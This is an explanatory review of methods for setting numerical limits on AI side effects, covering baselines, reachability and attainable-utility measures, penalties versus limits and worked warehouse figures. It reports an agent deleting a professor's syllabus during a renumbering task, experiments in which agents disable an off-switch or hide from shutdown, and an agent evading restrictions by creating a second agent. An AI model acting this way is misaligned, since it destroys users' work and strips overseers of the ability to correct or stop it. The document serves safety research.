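# Setting Numerical Limits on the Side Effects of AI Systems

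## What a numerical limit on side effects has to specify

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Some side effects are harmless, but others take away options that people wanted to keep. One proposal is to measure this loss and reject any plan whose measured loss exceeds a fixed limit. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the loss, because the limit is meaningless until someone has decided which options count and what to compare the plan with.

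In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had used Anthropic's model Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were later recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service, so the lasting damage was small. Without that copy, Baude would have lost every later use of the notes, such as teaching from them the following year. This kind of harm is called option loss, which is how much less someone can achieve or reach after an action than they could have without it.

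Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the problem its standard form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to consider the electrical socket, the walls and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since a random change disrupts an environment that may already reflect what people want. These concerns motivate the search for a general measure of "change to the environment", which a designer could use to steer the robot towards gentler methods or to give it a limited "budget" of impact.

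The same concern now applies to software agents that act through tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly studied it at evaluation time, for instance by having a language model imitate the real tools so that they can find risky actions without real consequences. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as risks to underwrite, offers a definition precise enough for a contract. An action has side effects if it changes a designated outside component (a ledger, a database, a message to a third party) in a way that doing nothing would not, and if the agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within agreed thresholds of time and cost. Because this is a yes-or-no test, it does not supply the quantity that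 a numerical limit needs.

### States, actions and what remains attainable

The usual quantities come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, the "agent", learns how to act from numerical rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. An action leads from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. A reward is the number the agent receives for what it does in a state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

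Attainable utility is the best result that any policy could still achieve for a given goal from a given state, whether or not the agent ever pursues that goal. Breaking the vase reduces the attainable utility of "put flowers in the vase" to zero but leaves that of "sweep the corridor" roughly unchanged. Designers can therefore choose some auxiliary goals, meaning goals other than the task, and measure how much an action changes the attainable utility of each.

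Nobody knows which goals people will turn out to have, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found in *Conservative Agency* that this mattered less than one might expect. They generated auxiliary goals at random for agents in small grid-shaped worlds. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, although none of them described the side effects to avoid. Their explanation is that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go together with the ability to pursue others. The result is encouraging but comes from very simple worlds, in which an agent can only move in four directions or stand still. A random goal is likely to involve the one crate or vase in such a world, but much less likely to involve a given object in an office.

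### The baseline

Every measure of option loss compares what happens with another course of events, called the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say that any notion of low impact requires a baseline, a measure of impact, and a model for predicting the effects of actions. Three baselines are in common use.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes by itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

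A designer can instead compare the present with the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, since that would have happened anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will break if it stays on the belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken. The rescued vase therefore counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, so the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

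The remaining baseline, often called stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's latest position. Each effect counts against the agent only once, when it acts, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break whether or not the agent paused. The remedy is to predict what would happen after the action and after the pause if the agent did nothing further, and to compare the two futures.

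*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even this repair has a gap. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. The forward prediction penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted does give it a reason to close the door, so the paper recommends this baseline over the stepwise one that the group had favoured in 2018.

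It is sensible for the agent to close a door it opened but absurd for it to undo its rescue of the vase, because the task required the rescue and did not require an open door. None of the three baselines contains that information. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest comparing whole policies over a window of several steps. The agent then has a reason to reverse recent changes but leaves alone older ones, which other people may have come to rely on.

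A limit must also specify what "doing nothing" means. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Amodei and colleagues proposed replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe, if not very effective. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead treat the baseline as what happens by default, however bad, and use it to filter out events that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance. The choice of baseline affects which plans a limit allows. If the default is a crash, almost any plan preserves more options than the default, so a limit on a measure that counts only losses will allow almost any plan.

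### Measures of option loss

One way to measure side effects is by how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. This measure, called unreachability, is 0 when the agent is already in that state and 1 when it can never return. A single irreversible act raises unreachability to 1, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred, and no limit on the measure could allow the first while forbidding the second.

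Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to fix this. For every state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the reductions over all states. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can pull it out, scores worse than pushing it sideways because it closes off more states, even though both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense.

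Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, uses auxiliary goals instead of states. It counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve those goals, even though nobody minds a robot becoming more able to do what people want, because an agent can also gain ability by avoiding correction. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off and it hides. It can now achieve more for every auxiliary goal than it could if it were off, so a measure of losses alone would register no impact.

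The 2020 paper is based on the premise that side effects matter because people may want other tasks done later in the same place. It adds an unknown future task, which begins in whatever state the current task leaves behind, and gives the agent full credit if it can do that task at least as well as under the baseline. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

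These measures share a general form, which the 2018 paper sets out:

impact = Σᵢ wᵢ × f( Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(after acting) )

The index i runs over the options, represented by states or auxiliary goals. Vᵢ is the best value still attainable for option i, wᵢ is the weight of that option, and f turns a difference into a score. For relative reachability, f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For AUP, f takes the absolute size of the change. The result is a distance between what is attainable after acting and what would have been attainable under the baseline. Turner and colleagues also divide this distance by a scale, such as the impact of some mild action, because the raw figure's size is arbitrary.

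The formula does not specify whose options the Vᵢ describe. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that AUP and the reachability measures quantify what becomes impossible for the agent, not what people can do. These can easily differ in Baude's case, where the important question was whether the professor could still teach from his notes, regardless of what Claude could do with them.

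### A penalty or a limit

A designer who has a measure of impact can use it in two ways:

- Penalty: choose the plan that maximizes value − λ × impact.
- Limit: choose the plan that maximizes value, subject to impact ≤ τ.

Under a penalty, the weight λ sets how much task reward is needed to offset a given amount of impact, so any amount is allowed if the reward is high enough. A limit τ caps the impact regardless of the reward.

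Most work on side effects has used penalties rather than limits. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with the example of making an omelette. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking the eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. A well-chosen penalty would outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from cooking. This argument works against the rule they describe, which combines an all-or-nothing measure with a tolerance of zero. It is weaker against a limit on a graded measure, because the limit τ can be set high enough to allow breaking a few eggs. Part of the objection still applies, because someone has to know beforehand roughly how much loss the task requires.

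Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue the opposite for deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the task and the requirement, and only indirectly determines the level the system reaches. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level takes trial and error. In their example, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a search took seven complete training runs. Sometimes no coefficient works, as when they minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a set level. Every coefficient below 1 leads to the point where sin x is largest, and every coefficient above 1 to the point where it is zero. The best permitted answer lies between these points, and no coefficient makes it the minimum. When the problem is convex (roughly, when its curves never bend downward), the right coefficient does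 give the constrained answer, but one has to know it.

They also make a point about accountability, which may matter most for side effects. Other people can check and dispute a stated level, and they can see when it is raised. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. The AUP experiments illustrate how little one can learn from λ alone. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. This made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the agent incurred the full scaled penalty. The net reward was 1 − λ, and for any λ above 1 the agent never finished its task. If the goal had been worth 10, the same λ would have had a quite different effect. The ceiling τ, by contrast, does not depend on the units of the task reward.

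Ramirez and colleagues do not want constraints everywhere, since a penalty may suit a soft preference better. The case for a limit therefore depends on whether some losses are non-negotiable. Even then, a system that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

A designer can give priority to either the task or the limit on side effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts its assigned task first and reduces side effects within a slack, an allowed loss of task performance. The 2026 paper applies its acceptability constraint first, and the agent's own objective then determines the choice among the options that satisfy it. A limit on option loss follows this second order. A slack limits only the loss of task performance, so the side effects may still be large after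 the agent has reduced them as far as the slack allows.

### The limit as part of a safety specification

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which a system must come with a quantitative assurance of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and supplies evidence that others can audit. That evidence may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also allows for systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability.

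In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. A limit on option loss fits this scheme as it is. The number is the loss as a share of what would have remained attainable under the baseline, and the permissible set runs from 0 to τ. The verifier may return a range of values, so a plan can fail for lack of evidence. If the verifier can establish only that the loss is between 0.06 and 0.12, a limit of 0.1 rules out the plan, even though the true loss may be 0.07.

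Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and the pressure to optimize then stops. A limit meets this requirement because the system gains nothing by reducing its impact further once a plan is under τ. With a penalty, the system still gains from every further reduction, including reductions that come from interference or offsetting.

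In this scheme, τ is only a small part of the specification. The rest is the formula for impact, with its baseline, goals and weights. The scheme also depends heavily on the world model, which has to predict what would remain attainable after the plan and after the baseline, because nobody can observe this at the moment of decision. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to develop tools for this work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. A proof certificate is a quickly checkable argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. In the current version of the programme, ARIA is paying for an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents are meant to use to produce formally verified work.

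### A warehouse example

The figures below are made up for illustration. A warehouse robot must deliver a crate. Its operators may later want it to do four other jobs. If the robot simply waited, each of those jobs would be worth 10, for a total of 40. In Plan A the robot goes around the obstacles, in Plan B it pushes shelves aside, and in Plan C it cuts through a wall.

| Plan | Task value | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Later jobs in all | Loss | Loss as a share of 40 |
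|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (baseline) | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| A: go round | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| B: shove shelves aside | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| C: cut through a wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 25% |

The four jobs are the auxiliary goals, weighted equally, and the entries under them are attainable utilities. No plan makes any job more valuable than waiting would, so counting only losses gives the same result here as counting changes in both directions. The plans that do better at the task also reduce later options more. B and C have similar total losses, but B makes every job somewhat worse, while C leaves three jobs untouched and destroys the fourth.

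Suppose now that the robot's safety specification contains the line "τ = 0.1" and nothing else. If 0.1 is a share of the 40, the robot may destroy up to 4 points of later value, and Plan A alone passes. If it is 0.1 of a point, every plan fails, and the crate stays where it is. The unit is only one of the things that the line leaves open. Whoever writes the specification also has to settle:

- which jobs or states count, whose ability to do them matters, and how much weight each one carries;
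- which baseline applies, and what "waiting" amounts to if the robot is already halfway through a job;
- whether gains count as impact, or only losses;
- whether to add up the losses or look at the worst one, a choice that separates B from C far more sharply than the totals do;
- how far into the future to look, and whether the limit covers a single action, a whole plan or everything the robot does in a year;
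- whether the loss in question is the expected loss or the worst that could plausibly happen, and how sure the verifier must be of it;
- what happens if no plan passes;
- who chooses the number, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

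## What is counted, and over what period

A precise limit can still apply to the wrong quantity. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Several reactions yield the product, each with its own mix of waste, and the system's reward falls as the mass of waste rises. The system therefore looks for a reaction with high output and little waste. The reaction it chooses may release mostly toxic waste, when another would have released a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve this, because a high weight stops the plant and a low one risks a toxic release. A limit on mass has the same defect. A limit of 100 kilograms a day allows 90 kilograms of poison but forbids 110 kilograms of oxygen, and lowering it reduces the mass allowed without separating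 toxic waste from harmless waste.

Option loss reflects what people care about better than mass does, because poison in a river takes away uses of the river and oxygen does not. But researchers have measured option loss in several ways, so the meaning of "τ = 0.1" depends on which measure is used.

### What 0.1 means under each measure

Relative reachability begins with a score for how easily an agent in state x can get to state s:

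R(x; s) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy

N is the number of steps the journey takes. The score is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. The loss averages the reductions in this score over all |S| states:

loss = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max( R(baseline; s) − R(after acting; s), 0 )

The result lies between 0 and 1. With γ set to 1, distance does not matter, and in a deterministic world a loss of 0.1 means that a tenth of all states have become unreachable. With γ at 0.99, the loss can be 0.1 even if every state is still reachable. An agent that now needs ten extra steps to reach states that used to be nearby has a loss of roughly that size.

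Counting states also gives odd results. A room with ten vases, each either whole or broken, has 1,024 possible states. If all the vases start whole and the agent can break any of them, it can reach every state at the start. Breaking one vase removes the half of those states in which it is whole, and breaking a second brings the loss to three quarters. A limit of 0.1 therefore forbids breaking even one vase, while breaking the ninth and tenth adds almost nothing to the score. If the designer also records which of nine shelves each whole vase stands on, a vase has ten possible conditions instead of two, and breaking it removes nine tenths of the states. The same accident therefore scores 0.5 or 0.9 depending on how finely the designer describes the room. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps using human feedback, because people value some states much more than others.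 This would help, but the score would then depend mostly on the weights.

AUP counts goals instead. In the version of Turner and colleagues that divides by everything still attainable, the measure is:

impact = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(acting) − Qᵢ(doing nothing) | ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it began with the action in brackets. The figure would have no fixed range without the divisor, which makes 0.1 mean that the changes add up to a tenth of what the agent could have attained after doing nothing. Losses alone cannot take the figure above 1, but gains can. Goals with large rewards dominate the sum. If the first job in the warehouse were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, destroying the fourth job would reduce the total by about 1% and fall within almost any limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces attainable utilities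 with arbitrary scoring functions, so the meaning of 0.1 depends on the function chosen.

For the future-task measure in their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues calculate the agent's credit as:

credit = Σᵢ F(i) × the expected value of γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and Nᵢ′ is the number needed under the baseline. The credit depends on the larger of the two, so the agent gains nothing by doing better than the baseline. The credit lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is the baseline's credit minus the agent's. With γ at 1 in a deterministic world, a loss of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance that the next task is one the agent could have done and now cannot. An operator can understand and debate that figure. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely as the next goal, which brings back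 the problem with the vases, but F could instead come from records of what people request.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) adds up the weights of the goals that a plan makes unreachable for others. The weights can represent each goal's likelihood or importance. In the paper's example, a robot truck drips oil on every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. The truck's direct route to a factory blocks all three of the animals' goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that includes cleaning blocks only one goal. If the count instead covers the routes the animals had already planned, the same plan spoils two of three, because the raccoon can still reach its fountain but has to take a different route. With a limit of one half, the plan would be acceptable on the first count but not on the second. The choice of count matters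 because having to replan is a burden on people.

None of these measures directly tracks how much influence people keep. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a person's actions affect which state comes about. Reachability measures would show no change if an assistant left every state reachable but took over from a bystander in determining which one occurs. In the paper's randomly generated grid worlds, an assistant trained to help one user reduced a bystander's influence in 27–96% of cases, depending on the conditions. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that influence can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, so an agent could swap something people wanted for something they did not without changing this measure.

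The larger practical difficulty is that there is no list of the states an office or the internet can be in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require an agent's surroundings to be observable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort software agents' tool calls into five classes instead of using a number. The lowest class covers calls that only read, and the next covers calls whose effects the user can reverse exactly. The highest includes disclosures to outsiders, which no backup can undo. Exact reversal requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the user has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their registry puts 115 of 536 tools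 in the highest class.

Such classes are easier to apply than a share of all states, but they are a poor measure of magnitude, since deleting one file and deleting a thousand may fall into the same class. Even actions in the lowest class can cause loss. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which merely reading something prevents the agent from making a necessary change later.

### Early comparisons in grid worlds

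The experiments comparing these measures use toy environments. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each setting and averaged the results over 20 runs. They combined three baselines (the starting state, never having acted, and stepwise inaction) with three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0.

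| World and undesired behaviour | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the customer's dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All succeed | All succeed |
| Vase: rescues the vase, then puts it back | All succeed | Five of eight variants fail, one is mixed | All succeed |
| Box: pushes the box into a corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

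An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. The failing penalties in the first two rows mostly scored 0, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than having no penalty. In the box world, the unpenalized agent scored 0, and relative reachability and attainable utility each raised its score to nearly 1. Unreachability could not help because it gives every irreversible push the same penalty.

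These scores are a best case because, for each combination, the researchers chose the penalty weight that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, which took side effects into account. A designer who had that measure would have little need for the other measures. All the experiments used penalties rather than limits, so they show which quantities help guide an agent toward the intended behavior, but not what number would make a good limit.

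The 2020 paper counts side effects per episode, which is closer to what a limit requires. In its hardest worlds, the agent collects two coins among two boxes or three coins among three boxes, and can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where they stay. With no auxiliary reward, Krakovna and colleagues recorded two and three side effects per episode. Rewarding reversibility did not change these counts, because collecting a coin is irreversible. Computing the future-task reward exactly reduced the count to zero with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. Estimating the reward with a neural network worked in both worlds but left 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode, about a quarter and a third of the original counts. The same method left 0.12 in a world with a single vase. The error grew with the size of the world even at this tiny scale, and a limit checked against such an estimate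 would be subject to the same error.

A somewhat richer test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has agents build or remove patterns on a grid where some patterns change by chance. It reports side effects as a share of the maximum possible in each level. Simple penalties almost always reduced task performance. In one task, even mild penalties nearly stopped the agent from finding the exit and made it no safer.

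### Decreases or all change

AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent can gain ability by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues tested this reasoning in a grid world where the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps. AUP left the switch alone, but a version that counted only losses disabled it. That version did as well as full AUP in the four other test worlds. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in the off-switch world when the baseline was the agent never having acted, but not in another world where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

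The measured gain depends on what the agent compares, so counting all change is not enough. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "stay switched on" and the discount factor is the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with pausing for one step and then disabling it, the difference is 1. If it compares disabling the switch with shutting down, the difference is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. A limit of 10 would allow the act under the first comparison and forbid it under the second. The successful version of AUP predicted nine steps ahead, and a version without predictions failed the test.

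According to Krakovna and colleagues, penalizing an agent for every difference makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. In the warehouse, a robot might tidy the shelves on its way and raise each of the four later jobs from 10 points to 13. That is a change of 12 points in 40, or 30%, so a 25% limit on all changes would rule it out. A limit on decreases would count it as zero. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about their chemical plant. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide as it worked, it ought to use it, but a measure that counts all impact would discourage this.

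The extra strictness may also add little protection. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent could get round a restriction on its own gains by creating a second agent, whose abilities the measure does not attribute to the first. This does not get round a restriction on losses. An all-change limit may therefore block useful work by ordinary systems while a very capable one evades it.

A more promising approach is to apply the numerical limit to losses and protect the off-switch with a separate line in the specification. The drawback is that the specification must then define interference with correction. AUP was attractive partly because it seemed to discourage such interference without a definition.

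### Total loss or worst loss

In the warehouse, Plan B (20%) and Plan C (25%) both meet a 25% limit on total loss. The robot then chooses C because it does the task better, although it cuts the fourth job from 10 points to zero. A 30% limit on the worst-affected job would rule out C. B would still pass, because its worst-affected jobs fall from 10 points to 7, a loss of exactly 30%.

Which rule works better depends on the list of goals. A limit on the total becomes looser as the list grows. If the operators name forty equally valuable jobs instead of four, and C still destroys only one, its total loss is 2.5%. Anyone who wanted C to pass could add jobs that nobody will ever request. A limit on the worst loss becomes tighter as the list grows, because a long list is likely to include something the task itself makes impossible, such as leaving the crate where it was. This limit would be useless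 if applied to states, because any irreversible act puts at least one state out of reach, so breaking one vase and breaking a hundred would again score the same. A worst-loss limit suits a short list of jobs that people may want, and an average suits a long list or one drawn at random.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules in a small example. Several agents take turns playing with a doll, each entering the room from a different place, and the first must decide where to leave it. If it maximizes the others' expected value, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the distance to the farthest agent is smallest. If it counts only decreases in value from the starting position, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make one agent worse off. The second rule depends on how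 badly off someone ends up, regardless of how they started. A limit on the worst loss instead protects what each goal had under the baseline, so it does nothing for a goal that was already hard to achieve.

It also matters whether gains can cancel losses. Suppose a fourth plan doubled the value of the first warehouse job and destroyed the last. The net change would be zero, but setting each job's gain to zero before combining the jobs would give a loss of 25%. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that under their decrease-only rule an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it. This can happen when a single value function already combines several people's interests. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes that AI systems maximize an aggregate of human power, also expects some redistribution of power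 between people or between points in time. It leaves open whether this is undesirable. Under a limit on option loss, it is undesirable because a person who loses an option does not get it back when someone else gains one. Losses should therefore be calculated separately for each goal before they are combined.

A specification can contain both kinds of limit. If it caps the total loss at 25% and the loss on any one job at 30%, only Plans A and B qualify. Such a specification is harder to game by changing the list, but the designer must justify two numbers.

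### Per action, per task or over a lifetime

The period of a limit includes both how far ahead an effect still counts and how much activity the limit covers. The discount factor, γ, largely determines the first. With γ at 0.99, something available only after 100 steps counts for 37% of its value, and after 500 steps for less than 1%. Professor Baude would have needed his deleted notes the following year, so a measure that covered only the next few hours would have registered very little. Turner and colleagues got the best results in one of their worlds with γ at about 0.996. Lower values made the measure so sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a substantial penalty, and values closer to 1 required more experience to learn.

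A limit on each action is the weakest choice because small losses compound. A plan of fifty actions that each remove 1% of the remaining options passes a 1% limit at every step but leaves about 60% of the options at the end (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). This plan would exceed a 1% limit on the whole task, but losses can also compound across tasks. If the operators reset the baseline after each task, ten tasks that each remove 5% of the remaining options all pass a 5% limit, and together they remove about 40% of the original options (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

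Experiments with sequences of tasks show how one task can interfere with the next. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) tested robot planners on 100 ten-task sequences in each of 32 block-moving worlds. In one case, a planner that considered only the current task moved a block out of its way and into the space the next task needed. A planner that also estimated how much work future tasks would take avoided this by doing slightly more work at first. *No Reset* (2026) ran software agents through task sequences without restoring the environment between tasks, and found that some models became less accurate and that agents carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks. A series of tasks can also harm other people. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms. Each booking is trivial, but together they make it hard for anyone else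 to arrange a meeting.

One remedy is a cumulative account, which counts the losses from every task against a single limit. Under a lifetime limit of 25%, a robot that loses 5% per task can complete five tasks and must stop before the sixth. To spread the allowance evenly over ten tasks, the operators would have to hold each one to about 2.8%, but even Plan A, the mildest in the warehouse, loses 5%. They would also have to know roughly how many tasks are coming. The account has to cover the warehouse rather than the individual robot, since otherwise replacing the robot would reset the total. If restoring an option reduces the recorded loss, the robot has a reason to undo things, possibly including the results people asked for, but if it doesn't, the robot has no reason to repair the damage it causes.

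Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Comparing the warehouse with its condition on the robot's first day shows the 40% loss with no bookkeeping. But it also counts everything other people have changed since then against the robot, and restoring the original condition could destroy their work. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the second problem with text files that an agent had edited. Putting back a saved copy restored the original exactly but erased whatever a colleague had written in the meantime. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, but could not resolve overlapping edits.

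If the fixed baseline is the world in which the robot had never acted, changes made by other people are not counted against the robot. However, someone has to predict what a year without the robot would have looked like. Small differences grow over that time, and Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a world quite unlike the baseline. Chance also makes the prediction harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who may walk into a room and who knocks over a vase one time in ten. The right comparison depends on whether the person was going to knock it over on this occasion. A simulation can determine this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it in the real world.

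The window that Naiff and Goel propose, in which the baseline moves forward but lags behind the present, avoids most of these predictions, but old losses drop out of the calculation. A limit of 25% over any five consecutive tasks allows a loss of 5% per task indefinitely, and after fifty tasks about 92% of the original options would be gone. A window therefore limits how fast losses accumulate but not their total. This is acceptable for damage that people routinely repair, such as Plan B's displaced shelves, but a hole in a wall should count toward a lifetime total. Someone must therefore judge in advance which effects are recoverable, and such judgments vary. *Can You Undo It?* reports that when one of its authors rated 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the ratings matched the paper's own registry for only 75.

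## Measuring impact against a reference action

Even after a designer has decided what to count and over what period, the measured impact has no natural scale, because attainable utilities come from reward functions whose scale is largely arbitrary. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point per crate in one of its later jobs. If the designer awards 100 points per crate instead, the best way to do the job stays the same, but its attainable utility becomes a hundred times larger, and so does the measured loss when a plan interferes with it. A loss of 2 points becomes a loss of 200, so a plan that met a limit of 5 now exceeds it, even though the plan's effects on the warehouse are the same.

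Turner and colleagues give the general rule. If a designer multiplies a reward by a positive number c and adds a constant b at every step, the attainable utility Q becomes:

Q′ = c × Q + b ÷ (1 − γ)

The best policy stays the same. The impact is a difference between two attainable utilities, so the constant cancels out but the factor c remains.

The discount factor γ also changes the size of the raw numbers. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider goals with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. For any such goal, the largest possible change in attainable utility is just under 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is about 33 when γ is 0.97 and 250 when γ is 0.996. A limit of 40 on the average change per goal would therefore forbid nothing when γ is 0.97, but could forbid many irreversible acts when γ is 0.996. For changes that the agent can undo within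 ten steps, the bounds are 8.8 and 9.8, so γ also affects the measured impact of irreversible acts relative to reversible ones.

Penalties on the task reward have a related weakness. *Authority Before Utility* (2026) discusses it for language models that retrieve stored memories, some of which they are not allowed to use. Suppose a forbidden memory scores 2 points higher than a permitted one. A penalty of 3 excludes it, but if all the scores double while the penalty stays at 3, its advantage becomes 4 and it gets through. The paper proves that no fixed penalty can exclude such a memory under every rescaling, so its method removes forbidden memories before ranking the rest. A limit on option loss is also unaffected by rescaling the task reward, but it is affected by rescaling the auxiliary rewards, because the loss is measured in their units.

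### Two ways to normalize

AUP deals with this by dividing its penalty, the sum of the changes in attainable utility, by a scale:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Turner and colleagues offer as the scale either the penalty of some mild action or the total attainable utility under doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(doing nothing). The second choice requires all the auxiliary rewards to be positive. Naiff and Goel point out that dividing by this total is equivalent to weighting each goal by one over the total. The total varies with the agent's situation, whereas relative reachability divides by the number of states, which is fixed.

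Either choice removes the factor c. If every auxiliary reward is a hundred times larger, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold and their ratio does not change. The choices differ in how they handle the constant b. If the designer adds 1 point per step to each of the four later jobs in the warehouse, with γ at 0.9, each attainable utility rises by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the total under waiting rises from 40 to 80. The losses stay at 2, 8 and 10 points, but as shares of the total they fall from 5%, 20% and 25% to 2.5%, 10% and 12.5%. Under a 15% limit, only Plan A would have passed before the change, but all three plans pass after it.

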